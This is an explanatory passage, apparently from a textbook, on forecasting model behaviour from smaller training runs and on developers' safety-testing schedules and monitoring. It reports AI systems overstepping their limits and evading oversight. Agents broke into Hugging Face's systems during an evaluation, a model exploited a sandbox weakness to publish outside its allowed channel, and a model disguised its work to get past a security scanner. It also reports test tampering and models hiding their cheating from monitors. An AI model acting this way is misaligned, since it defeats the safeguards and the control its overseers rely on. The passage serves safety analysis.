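The same report includes a task on which extrapolating from the small models gave the wrong direction. In hindsight neglect, a model reads about someone who took a bet and has to say whether taking it was the right decision given the odds. For example, a player with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5 takes the bet and wins. The bet loses $89.50 on average, so the right answer is no. The worked examples in the prompt are all answered correctly, but in each one either a good bet wins or a bad bet loses. In the test question, the outcome doesn't match the quality of the bet.

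*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style overview, shows that accuracy on a test of judging bets is near 50% for the smallest models and falls below that at about 10²² operations of training compute. A likely reason is that very small models learn nothing from the examples and guess, while somewhat larger ones learn the wrong rule, that a bet was good if it won. A model that always follows this rule gets every test question wrong. GPT-4 reversed the decline, and OpenAI notes that Wei and colleagues had recently found similar reversals.

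OpenAI presents this task as evidence that some capabilities remain hard to predict, and doesn't say that it forecast GPT-4's result. A developer who had extended the trend from the smaller models would have expected GPT-4 to do worse than they did. The loss would not have helped, since it fell steadily across the whole range. A year later, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) still called for tests whose results developers could predict from scale.

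### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

One poorly tuned model can distort a prediction made from a series of smaller models. If the fourth model in the loss example had used a slightly unsuitable learning rate and finished at 2.05 instead of 2.024, the last drop would have been 0.23. Extending the last two drops would then give a final loss of 1.62 instead of 1.42. A fit through many runs is less sensitive, but it still depends on the developer tuning every model equally well. The full-size model also needs good settings, and finding them by trial and error at that size would take too much compute.

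Settings don't carry over automatically, because the effect of a learning rate depends on the width of the network. Suppose a layer produces its output by adding up n signals, each of size 1 and multiplied by a parameter of its own. A training step with learning rate η changes every parameter by η times the current error, so it changes the output by ηn times the error. If the loss is half the squared error, one step turns an error e into

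$$e' = (1-\eta n)\,e$$

With n = 100 and η = 0.01, a single step removes the error. With n = 1,600 and the same learning rate, each step multiplies the error by −15. The developer has to divide the learning rate by 16 to restore the small model's behavior.

A real network has several kinds of layers, and they need different corrections. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues (2022) worked out how the starting parameters and learning rate of each kind should change with width so that the best overall settings stay roughly the same. A developer can then tune a small model thoroughly and copy its settings to a large one, a procedure they call μTransfer. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion, which did better than the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took about 7% as much compute as the pretraining run.

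μTransfer doesn't cover everything. Yang and colleagues leave out regularization settings such as weight decay, whose best values also depend on the amount of data. Weight decay was the setting that decided whether and when many of the small arithmetic networks grokked. The method also tells a developer which settings to use, and not what the large model will do.

### Reproducing large-scale failures in small models

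Teams training large models have reported runs that became unstable even though small models with the same settings had trained stably. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman et al., 2023) showed that training small models at unusually high learning rates can provoke the same kinds of failure. The example above shows why this can work. A layer with 100 signals and a learning rate of 0.16 blows up in exactly the same way as a layer with 1,600 signals and a learning rate of 0.01, because ηn is 16 in both.

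Wortsman and colleagues studied two failures that other teams had described. In one, the scores that decide which tokens a model attends to grow very large. In the other, the model's raw outputs drift away from the log probabilities they should represent. This can happen because adding the same amount to every output leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the loss does not penalize the drift. Both failures appeared in small models trained at high learning rates, and the remedies that had worked at large scale also worked in these models. In two cases, the researchers could predict an instability before it appeared by tracking how the sizes of the network's internal signals and gradients changed with scale.

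A pilot run that uses the planned settings can therefore miss a problem that a deliberately harsh pilot would expose. A harsh pilot helps most when developers know what to look for. Both failures had already occurred in large models, and the researchers knew which quantities to measure.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning had no established scaling law until recently, although companies were rapidly spending more compute on it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for one. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they gave the model 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems and recorded the average pass rate. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

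$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. They fitted the curve to the first part of a run, usually leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises quickly and irregularly. They then extended the curve and continued the run, and in their three main tests the run followed the extended curve. The last two columns of the table come from putting their published fits into the formula.

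| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Continued to (GPU-hours) | Share of total gain when the fit stopped | Share of total gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, large batches | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |
| Llama-4 Scout, a larger model | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |
| 8 billion parameters, standard batches | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |

Three repeated runs gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so Khatri and colleagues treat 0.02, or 2 percentage points, as the margin of error. That margin is small, but in all three tests most of the improvement had already happened when the fit stopped. In the largest run, the curve predicts that doubling the compute would raise the pass rate by at most 3 points, so assuming no further change would have been about as accurate.

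The forecast of the ceiling is more impressive. A power law of the kind used in pretraining, fitted to the same part of the largest run, gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem every time. When the researchers dropped the data from before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times, and the run leveled off near 0.65. (A ceiling applies to unlimited compute, so the power law would have been less wrong at 100,000 GPU-hours.)

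These tests extended a run by a factor of two or three, whereas OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on its predecessor, o1. The fitted curve also applies only to one model and one set of training data. Nobody could have worked out Scout's ceiling of 0.71 from the smaller model's curves. Khatri and colleagues leave it to future work to find a law that connects model sizes, so there is not yet a way to predict a large model's reinforcement learning results from smaller models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's loss.

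Khatri and colleagues also limit their claim to stable recipes, and a developer may not know that a recipe is unstable until it fails. Their starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and one modeled on DeepSeek's broke down after about 6,000. In another group of runs, performance sometimes collapsed partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued the 8-billion-parameter model, but Scout stayed unstable even after repeated restarts. A curve fitted before any of these failures would have shown steady improvement. One useful warning sign was the share of answers cut off at the length limit. When it reached 10 to 15%, training usually became unstable and did not recover by itself. With the recipe they finally recommend, it stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training on the smaller model.

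Short trials can also rank recipes in the wrong order. When the researchers let the model write answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of about 14,000, it improved more slowly but had a higher ceiling, 0.645 against 0.610. According to the fitted curves, at 4,000 GPU-hours, roughly the compute used in their quick trials, the short-answer recipe had achieved 70% of its total gain and the long-answer recipe 12%. A developer who compared pass rates at that point would have rejected the better recipe. Fitting a curve helps, since a forecast made halfway through the long-answer run correctly showed further improvement.

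The forecasts predict the pass rate on problems like those in training. With small batches, this pass rate kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stopped improving. An accurate forecast of the pass rate can therefore be a poor guide to the ability that the developer cares about.

Later work raises doubt about whether the S-shaped curve is the right one. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both agreed well with the data in the fitted range, but their predictions diverge beyond it. The illustration below uses an S-shaped curve that starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 70% and reaches its midpoint at 1,000 units of compute (with B = 0.8), along with the straight line tangent to it at that midpoint.

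| Compute | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 36.2% | 35.8% |
| 1,000 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 2,500 | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 68.0% |
| 40,000 | 67.5% | 81.9% |

A developer with data from 400 to 2,500 units couldn't tell the two curves apart, because they differ by less than half a point there. At 40,000 units they differ by 14 points, and somewhat later the straight line passes 100%, which is impossible. In the 2026 experiments, which curve forecast later scores better depended on the training run and the benchmark. The average over five benchmarks was smoother than some of the individual scores, so a good fit to an average is weak evidence that a developer can forecast any one of them.

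### Smaller runs as evidence of alignment

In August 2026 OpenAI also used smaller runs to gather evidence about safety before a large one. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest level of concern for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold during "smaller-scale training and evaluations", which it said were meant to assess model behavior, check its safeguards, and gather more evidence of alignment.

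Safeguards are the easiest thing to check with a small run, because the isolated environments and monitoring software can be the same as in a large one, although a stronger model will test them harder. Small runs can also expose faults that don't depend on size, such as a grader that accepts wrong answers. Evidence that the large run will produce an aligned model is much harder to get, since it requires extrapolating from the behavior of smaller models.

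OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, ten days after the announcement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company did so once new safety and security requirements were in place. Those requirements concern the training environment, and the explanation doesn't mention what the smaller runs had shown about alignment.

The post does give alignment results for Astra itself. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the July attack, along with a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer rejected one of the model's actions, and Astra never tried to get around the rejection. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra also reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received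 about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. OpenAI warns in the card that evaluation awareness limits what such results show.

These figures compare two models that were well into training, while the run on hold was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI has not published the size or number of the smaller runs, the behaviors it measured in them, or what result would have kept the large run on hold. It also has not said whether it compared runs of different sizes to look for a trend. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the smaller runs supported the decision to restart.

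Later events give reason for caution, though they aren't a direct test. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a month after the restart, but the reports don't say whether that model came from the restarted run. OpenAI also halted training of its most capable models in September, after an internal research model used a misconfiguration to get limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that reinforcement learning resumed on October 1 with that access barred. A LessWrong post, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, objects to how quickly OpenAI moved. It argues that nobody could know a model is aligned after only a few days of training, and suggests that OpenAI trained a newer model, which it ran as a swarm of 10,000 agents, for only that long.

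Small runs give weak evidence about rare misbehavior because it may not appear in the tests. Suppose that the share of tasks in which a model attempts unauthorized access grows in proportion to compute, from 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% in three small runs to 1% in the full run, which has ten times the compute of the largest small one. If the developer gives each small model 500 tests, the chance that all three show no attempts is 57%. Three zeros would look reassuring and give no trend to extrapolate, yet the full model would attempt unauthorized access in about ten of every 1,000 tasks. OpenAI avoided this in its HumanEval forecasts by leaving out every problem that a small model never solved. A developer looking for dangerous behavior can't leave those cases out, but it can design tests that tempt the model more strongly, so that even the small models sometimes fail.

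Larger models may also misbehave in ways that small ones never discover. In the traffic simulation, only networks above a certain size learned to stop a car on the ramp. The closest thing to a scaling law for an alignment failure is Gao and colleagues' formula for over-optimization, whose coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. They could fit it because a gold model scored every answer. No developer has published a comparable curve for deception or unauthorized access, fitted to small runs and checked against a large one.

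### Forecasting when a model will cross a danger threshold

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, an undated template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones, includes a plan for forecasting dangerous capabilities from smaller runs. A company that adopts it promises to "develop scaling laws to forecast how much training compute" its models would need to reach certain benchmark scores, which the company fills in. The benchmarks include general tests such as MMLU and tests related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. The company also shares its forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months.

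Once a model reaches a threshold, the company must write a safety case before training its leading model further. The safety case draws on test results, scaling laws and records of the model's behavior to show that the next increase in scale won't produce a hazardous capability for which the company has no protections. A third party must approve the safety case.

Suppose a developer's models score 20%, 26%, 32% and 38% on a test of laboratory knowledge at 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of compute, and the threshold is 50%. The score rises by 6 points with each doubling, so it should reach the threshold after two more doublings, at 32 units. If the true gain is 7 points per doubling, the score will reach 50% at about 26 units, and if the gain is 5 points, at about 42.

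The forecast also assumes that the tests brought out each model's full abilities. If better prompting or tools would add 6 points to every score, the crossing comes at 16 units, half the forecast amount. METR's template therefore asks developers to try several set-ups when they test agents. The forecast further assumes that a unit of compute is equally effective throughout. If a new training method makes each unit as effective as two old ones, the model again crosses at 16 units. Effective compute adjusts for this, but developers have to estimate the adjustment and can't know the effect of methods they haven't yet invented. In reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues found that changing the training recipe can change the performance ceiling as well as the speed of improvement.

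The forecast also works only if the score keeps rising smoothly. A straight line fitted against the logarithm of compute would miss a reversal like the one in hindsight neglect, or a jump in a task that needs ten correct steps. The template limits this risk by requiring new tests each time effective compute grows fourfold, so each forecast has to hold only over that range.

Finally, the benchmark has to be a good proxy for the danger. METR acknowledges in its template that simple benchmarks are only approximate proxies, and tells developers to set the thresholds well below expert performance. This margin protects against a model that becomes dangerous slightly before the benchmark indicates, but not against one that becomes dangerous through a skill the benchmark doesn't test. It also doesn't cover propensity, since a model can stay below every threshold and still deceive its users.

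## When do developers test during training, and what can a schedule miss?

METR's template asks developers to run new tests each time effective compute grows fourfold. Such rules date from 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to test their models at regular points in training. Anthropic has since moved to publishing a report every three to six months, and OpenAI now monitors its most capable models throughout reinforcement learning. Any schedule leaves gaps between tests, so its value depends on how much a model can change during those gaps.

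### Counting in effective compute

Effective compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a company that triples its operations and makes its algorithms three times as efficient has increased its effective compute ninefold, because the old algorithms would have needed nine times the original number of operations to get the same result.

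Developers schedule tests by multiples of effective compute. Suppose a company tested its last model at 1 unit and is now training one that will reach 9. Testing at every doubling would mean tests at 2, 4 and 8 units, while testing at every fourfold increase would mean a single test at 4 units. Either way, the company can also test the finished model.

Underestimating algorithmic progress can delay a test. Suppose a new run uses 1.3 times the operations of the last tested model, and the company thinks its algorithms are 3 times as efficient. By that estimate, effective compute has grown 3.9-fold, so a rule that requires a test after each fourfold increase doesn't require one yet. If the algorithms are really 5 times as efficient, effective compute has grown 6.5-fold and the test is overdue.

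### The schedules of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) sorts models into AI Safety Levels, modeled loosely on the US biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. Level 3 covers models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that show early signs of being able to copy themselves without human help. Anthropic promised to look for warning signs of level 3 during training and to pause before a model's abilities outgrew the protections in place.

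The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the original schedule, which required Anthropic to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning. A model counted as level 3 even if it became dangerous only after extra post-training that cost less than 1% of its original training, so testers had to consider what such post-training could add to the checkpoint they were testing.

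OpenAI (2023) followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, in which it promised to test before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability. This included testing whenever effective compute had more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. OpenAI said it would periodically evaluate checkpoints and would test both raw pretrained models and versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, with no safeguards in place.

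OpenAI rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and said it would keep developing a model only if the risk, after protective measures, was high or below. If OpenAI expected a model to reach the critical level, it also had to have sufficient protections ready by the time the model got there.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025. Nine of them, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, specify when or how often to run tests, while Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA do not. Eight of the twelve state conditions under which they would halt development.

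### How much training fits between two tests

Suppose a developer tests a model each time its effective compute has grown by a factor of k, and the last test falls exactly at the end of the run. The previous test took place when the run had used 1/k of its total, so the share of the run between the two tests is

$$1-\frac{1}{k}$$

More frequent tests shrink this gap, but the number of tests rises quickly.

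| Growth between tests | Share of the run in the final interval | Tests due while effective compute grows 64-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 9% | 43 |
| 1.5× | 33% | 10 |
| 2× | 50% | 6 |
| 4× | 75% | 3 |
| 6× | 83% | 2 |

If a training run uses compute at a steady rate for 100 days and the developer tests the model each time total compute quadruples, the tests fall on about days 6, 25 and 100. The developer gets no scheduled results for the 75 days between the last two. If a run ends between two scheduled tests, the developer has to add a test of the finished model. For example, if tests are scheduled at 4, 16 and 64 units of compute and the run stops at 60, 73% of the training comes after the test at 16.

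A long gap between tests is harmless if the behavior has already settled. In Wilam's code model, most of the loss curves for Python grammar had stopped falling by 4% of the way through training, so even a sixfold schedule would have measured them well before the end. But in Wu and Tang's experiments, the models stopped tampering with their tests for about 15 steps and then resumed after step 25. A fourfold schedule with a test at step 20 would not have required another until step 80.

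### What 300 clean trials establish

Each test can also miss rare behavior. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is $(1-p)^{300}$, which is about 5% for p = 1%. A developer who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials without a failure.

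That limit applies only to the tested checkpoint. Suppose a model cheats in 0.5% of its attempts. A test of 300 attempts has a 22% chance of finding no cheating. If each step of reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.5, as in the earlier example of a spreading strategy, the model will cheat in 94% of its attempts 20 steps later.

Developers can combine results from several checkpoints into a single limit on the failure rate only if the rate was the same at all of them, and they were running the tests to find out whether it was. Under that assumption, three checkpoints with 300 clean trials each make 900 clean trials, which would put the failure rate below about 0.33%.

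### A buffer wide enough for the interval

To create a safety buffer, a developer sets the alarm threshold well below the dangerous level of ability, so that a model that falls just short of the threshold in one test cannot become dangerous before the next. Anthropic began with a sixfold buffer and a fourfold testing interval.

Suppose a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute and would trigger a test's alarm at 10, a sixfold buffer. If developers test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a model that passes at 9.9 units is next tested at 39.6. It triggers the alarm then, when the danger level is still about 1.5 times higher. With only a threefold buffer, the alarm would be at 20 units, so a model could pass at 19 and reach the danger level of 60 before its next test at 76.

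The remaining factor of 1.5 has to cover everything else that can go wrong, including the time that testing takes. In the 100-day run, suppose a model narrowly passes on day 6.25 and each round of tests takes two weeks while training continues. The next test begins on day 25 and its results arrive on day 39, but the model reaches six times its day-6.25 compute on day 37.5. The developer would have to pause training while waiting for the results, or make the buffer larger.

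Testers may also fail to draw out everything a model can do. If better prompts and tools helped as much as doubling the effective compute, the model in the first example would become dangerous at 30 units, before the test at 39.6. In a reply to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy acknowledged that one of the company's assessments had drawn out significantly less than the models could do. The employee argued that the risk was still low because the models were so far from the thresholds. If so, the buffer was large enough to cover the shortfall, though outsiders can't easily check its size.

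Anthropic dropped the fixed sixfold buffer in October 2024, along with a rule about spending 1% of compute on drawing out a model's abilities. It said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set a precise buffer, and promised to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect test results. Its view of the science is fair, since individual skills are hard to forecast, but informal estimates give outsiders no number to check.

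### Testing the finished model instead

A developer can also rely on a test of the finished model, with or without a buffer. This test requires no forecast, so it avoids the main weakness of a buffer, but it has other weaknesses.

| What happens | Buffer with tests during training | Test of the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| An ability grows steadily with effective compute | Works if the buffer exceeds the interval | Works |
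| An ability jumps near the end of the run | Fails if the jump is larger than the buffer | Works if testers can draw the ability out |
| The model learns late in training to recognize tests | Earlier results remain useful | May fail |
| The model does harm during training or internal use | Can stop the run in time | Comes too late |
| Someone adds tools or fine-tuning after release | Works if the buffer has room left | Fails unless the developer tests again |

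A compute buffer works only for abilities that grow fairly regularly with compute. In the earlier example of a ten-step task, the success rate rises from 11% to 60% as accuracy per step goes from 80% to 95%. If the alarm is set at a 20% success rate and the danger level at 50%, a model could pass both between two tests. The developer can reduce this risk by basing the alarm on accuracy per step instead.

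A buffer is of little use for propensities such as honesty, because nobody knows how much more training compute would turn an honest model into one that deceives its users. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor, although it was better at some kinds of work. Developers who want to know how honest a model is have to measure its honesty directly, and as often as it might change.

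Testing the finished model would have given the right answer for the division run, because by step 1,000,000 the network could divide. A final test can fall short when a model does damage before training ends or behaves well only during the test.

### Why compute is a poor clock for reinforcement learning

A schedule tied to compute relies on each multiple of compute changing a model by a similar amount. Reinforcement learning can change behavior a great deal while adding little to the total. Suppose a company uses 100 units of effective compute for pretraining and 10 for reinforcement learning. The total grows by only 10% during reinforcement learning, so a rule that requires a test at every twofold or fourfold increase would not require one. If the company tests the model anyway and then uses another 100 units for reinforcement learning, the total rises from 110 to 210, which is still less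 than a doubling. Reinforcement learning compute would have grown elevenfold without either rule requiring another test.

The same amount of reinforcement learning can also produce very different amounts of progress, as Khatri and colleagues found when they compared training recipes with short and long answers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) tried to address this problem by requiring a full assessment when a model's results on automated tests in risky areas had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would suggest. Gains from reinforcement learning could then count toward the trigger if they raised the scores. The policy also required a full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. It used calendar time because Anthropic had no more precise metric for estimating those improvements.

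Calendar time is a reasonable substitute for effective compute while progress is steady. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows threefold in six months. Anthropic's 2026 policy describes a doubled pace of progress as two years' progress in one. At that pace, ninefold annual growth would become 81-fold, or ninefold in six months, which would exceed a sixfold buffer. A developer with a fixed calendar interval would need to shorten it when progress speeds up, which is also when its staff have the least time.

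A developer could also test again whenever the model's behavior has moved more than a set amount since the last tested checkpoint. Gao and colleagues measured how far a model had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence between the two. Such a rule would trigger tests during reinforcement learning even if that training used little compute. But the divergence is an average over many answers, so a behavior that appears in one attempt in 10,000 would barely affect it.

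### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic loosened its schedule in stages. In October 2024 it extended the three-month interval to six months. Anthropic explains in the policy's change log that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. The trade-off matters because a quick test that fails to draw out a model's abilities can be worse than a slower one that succeeds.

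The new version of Anthropic's RSP required a full assessment only after a preliminary check showed that one was due, and Anthropic promised to run these checks "routinely". A critic in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that this was weaker than promising a full assessment at least every six months. For example, if the preliminary checks were two months apart, a full assessment could come almost eight months after the last one. An Anthropic employee disputed the objection in a reply.

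In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this scheme with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The current version, in force since July, no longer ties tests to effective compute. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its models' abilities and tendencies, its protections, and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It still publishes system cards with its new models.

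The reports cover public models and some internal ones, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research. The 30 days begin when Anthropic makes that determination, so it partly controls its own deadline.

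A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic starts using a model internally the day after that cutoff, the model might not appear in a regular report for about seven months. The reports don't cover models still in training unless Anthropic also uses them internally.

Anthropic explains the wider retreat from fixed commitments by arguing that if one company pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace. It now promises to delay development only for models that could automate AI research on a large scale, and only if it has a clear lead over its competitors or strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good protections. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

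In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI think the new reports make Anthropic more transparent, though the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. They also think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't keep, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

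### OpenAI's monitoring between tests

OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires protections during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. Such a model could be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might be at that level for cyberattacks.

That month, OpenAI announced that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior "throughout all of training". It also began applying its main alignment methods at more stages of reinforcement learning for its most capable models. The announcement doesn't specify what evidence is enough, or what result would stop a run, such as the large one OpenAI was then holding back.

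OpenAI's detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. The investigators check the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior or attempts to defeat safeguards. If staff receive a highest-priority alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

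OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since August 7, it has also required it for every use of Astra with tools. Before the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI monitored internal use and its largest reinforcement learning runs, but not every training run or test in which a model had tools.

Monitoring can catch changes between tests, so it could have caught Wu and Tang's models soon after they returned to tampering. But it covers only what a model does on its training tasks. If none of those tasks calls for a certain dangerous skill, monitoring won't reveal it, and the developer still needs a test designed to bring it out. Penalizing what the monitor catches may also teach the model to hide its cheating, as Deng and colleagues warned.

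OpenAI also wants to make the decision to continue a run more formal, using the safety cases it proposed in September. Safety-critical industries have long used such documents. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context.

A safety case for continuing training is harder to write than one for deployment, because the model to be assessed doesn't exist yet. A developer would need to show that the current checkpoint is safe, that the next stretch of training is unlikely to change it by more than some amount, and that monitors would catch a larger change in time to stop the run. A clean test result supports only the first of these claims. Evidence for the other two would have to come from earlier runs, smaller runs and tests of the monitors.

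Outside evaluators could check such an argument if they could test checkpoints during the run. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments are meant to validate its safety claims and protect against blind spots. But outsiders often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

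Under agreements that OpenAI signed in November, assessors can receive access to training checkpoints, but a model may have changed considerably by the time an assessor finishes with one. Anthropic's policy asks outsiders to review nearly complete versions of its Risk Reports and publish comments, but it doesn't promise them checkpoints to test. The policy requires this review when a report covers models that can automate AI research and leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, asks for a review.

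### The EU's requirements

The EU's Code of Practice sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their obligations under the AI Act. According to the text METR quotes, companies that sign it must define measurable tiers for each serious risk, based on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached, so there is always a next threshold whose distance the company can estimate. This requirement doesn't specify how large that distance should be.

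The Code also calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues note that it doesn't define the term. Depending on the reading, appropriate access could mean a few days to question a finished model or several months of checkpoints.

Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under the EU's rules, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if post-training changes the model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk. Requiring an update when capabilities change suits reinforcement learning better than requiring one at a set amount of compute, but it depends on someone noticing the change.

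These documents mostly concern models that people are already using. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to show how it complies with EU and Californian law, covers externally deployed models. It covers internally deployed models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around human oversight. A mid-run checkpoint would usually fall outside it. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

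### The right checkpoint, tested for too short a time

Testing the right checkpoint can still miss misbehavior if the test is unlike the model's real work. In 2026 OpenAI developed a general-purpose model that could work by itself for very long periods, and announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI gave a limited number of employees access and monitored their use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model misbehaved in ways that none of the company's existing tests had captured, and that OpenAI paused access.

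Most of the trouble came from the model's persistence. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one kept looking for a way around it. In one case, it spent about an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment to publish a result on a public site, although its instructions allowed it to post only to an internal channel. In another, a security scanner blocked what it was trying to do, and it disguised its work until the scanner no longer recognized it. Each action could look acceptable by itself, so safeguards that judged actions one at a time missed the pattern.

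A short test can easily miss such behavior, even if the risk is the same in every hour of work. Suppose a developer runs 300 tests of six minutes each and sees no failures. That is 30 hours of work, which shows with 95% confidence that the model fails less than about once every 10 hours. But at a rate of one failure in 10 hours, the chance of at least one failure in a 24-hour session is

$$1-e^{-24/10}\approx 91\%$$

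A model can pass 300 six-minute tests and still fail in nearly every 24-hour session. To show that fewer than 1% of 24-hour sessions contain a failure, the developer would need to run about 300 of them without a failure, which would take 240 times as much model time as the six-minute tests.

The situation was probably worse, because the risk may change from hour to hour. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions. The model that spent an hour looking for a weakness would also have passed any test that ended after half an hour.

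OpenAI used the failures to write new tests and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in real use. It trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and it built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehavior. OpenAI judged the cases the safeguards missed to be of low severity. When it described these changes in July 2026, it said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring limited access.

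That evidence is encouraging but limited. The model didn't necessarily attempt the same misbehavior in each replay, so the comparison is rough, and a test based on a known failure is best at finding that failure again. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can cover every failure, and that developers should introduce a model gradually under monitoring. This makes sense when the model has limited access and staff can reverse its failures, but it would be a poor plan for a model that could do irreversible damage the first time it misbehaved.

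### The cost of testing and the room in the promises

Frequent testing takes compute and time that could go to other work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute of the model activity it watches, though the figure varies widely between tasks. It also says that moving its research to more secure environments caused great cost and delay. Companies can save time by automating their tests. In its 2025 coverage of OpenAI's revised framework, The Decoder mentioned reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, said that automation had allowed "a good balance".

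Automation makes it easier to repeat a test on every checkpoint, which would close many of the gaps in the table. It helps less with sessions that take the model many hours, or with expert work on drawing out hidden abilities. A developer could run quick automated tests often and reserve the more demanding ones for large changes, as Anthropic's two-stage scheme did. But this works only if the quick tests detect the changes that matter. A model whose average scores on the quick tests stay flat while its honesty declines would never trigger the thorough assessment.

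The wording of the promises also leaves companies a lot of freedom. "Routinely", "appropriate" and "stronger evidence" can describe careful practice, but an outsider can't easily tell when a company has broken a promise that uses them. The original fourfold rule was easier to check in principle, although an outsider would still have needed the company's estimate of effective compute. Even detailed thresholds may change. In July 2026 Anthropic again revised its definition of dramatic acceleration in AI research, and acknowledged that the threshold had been difficult to put into practice.

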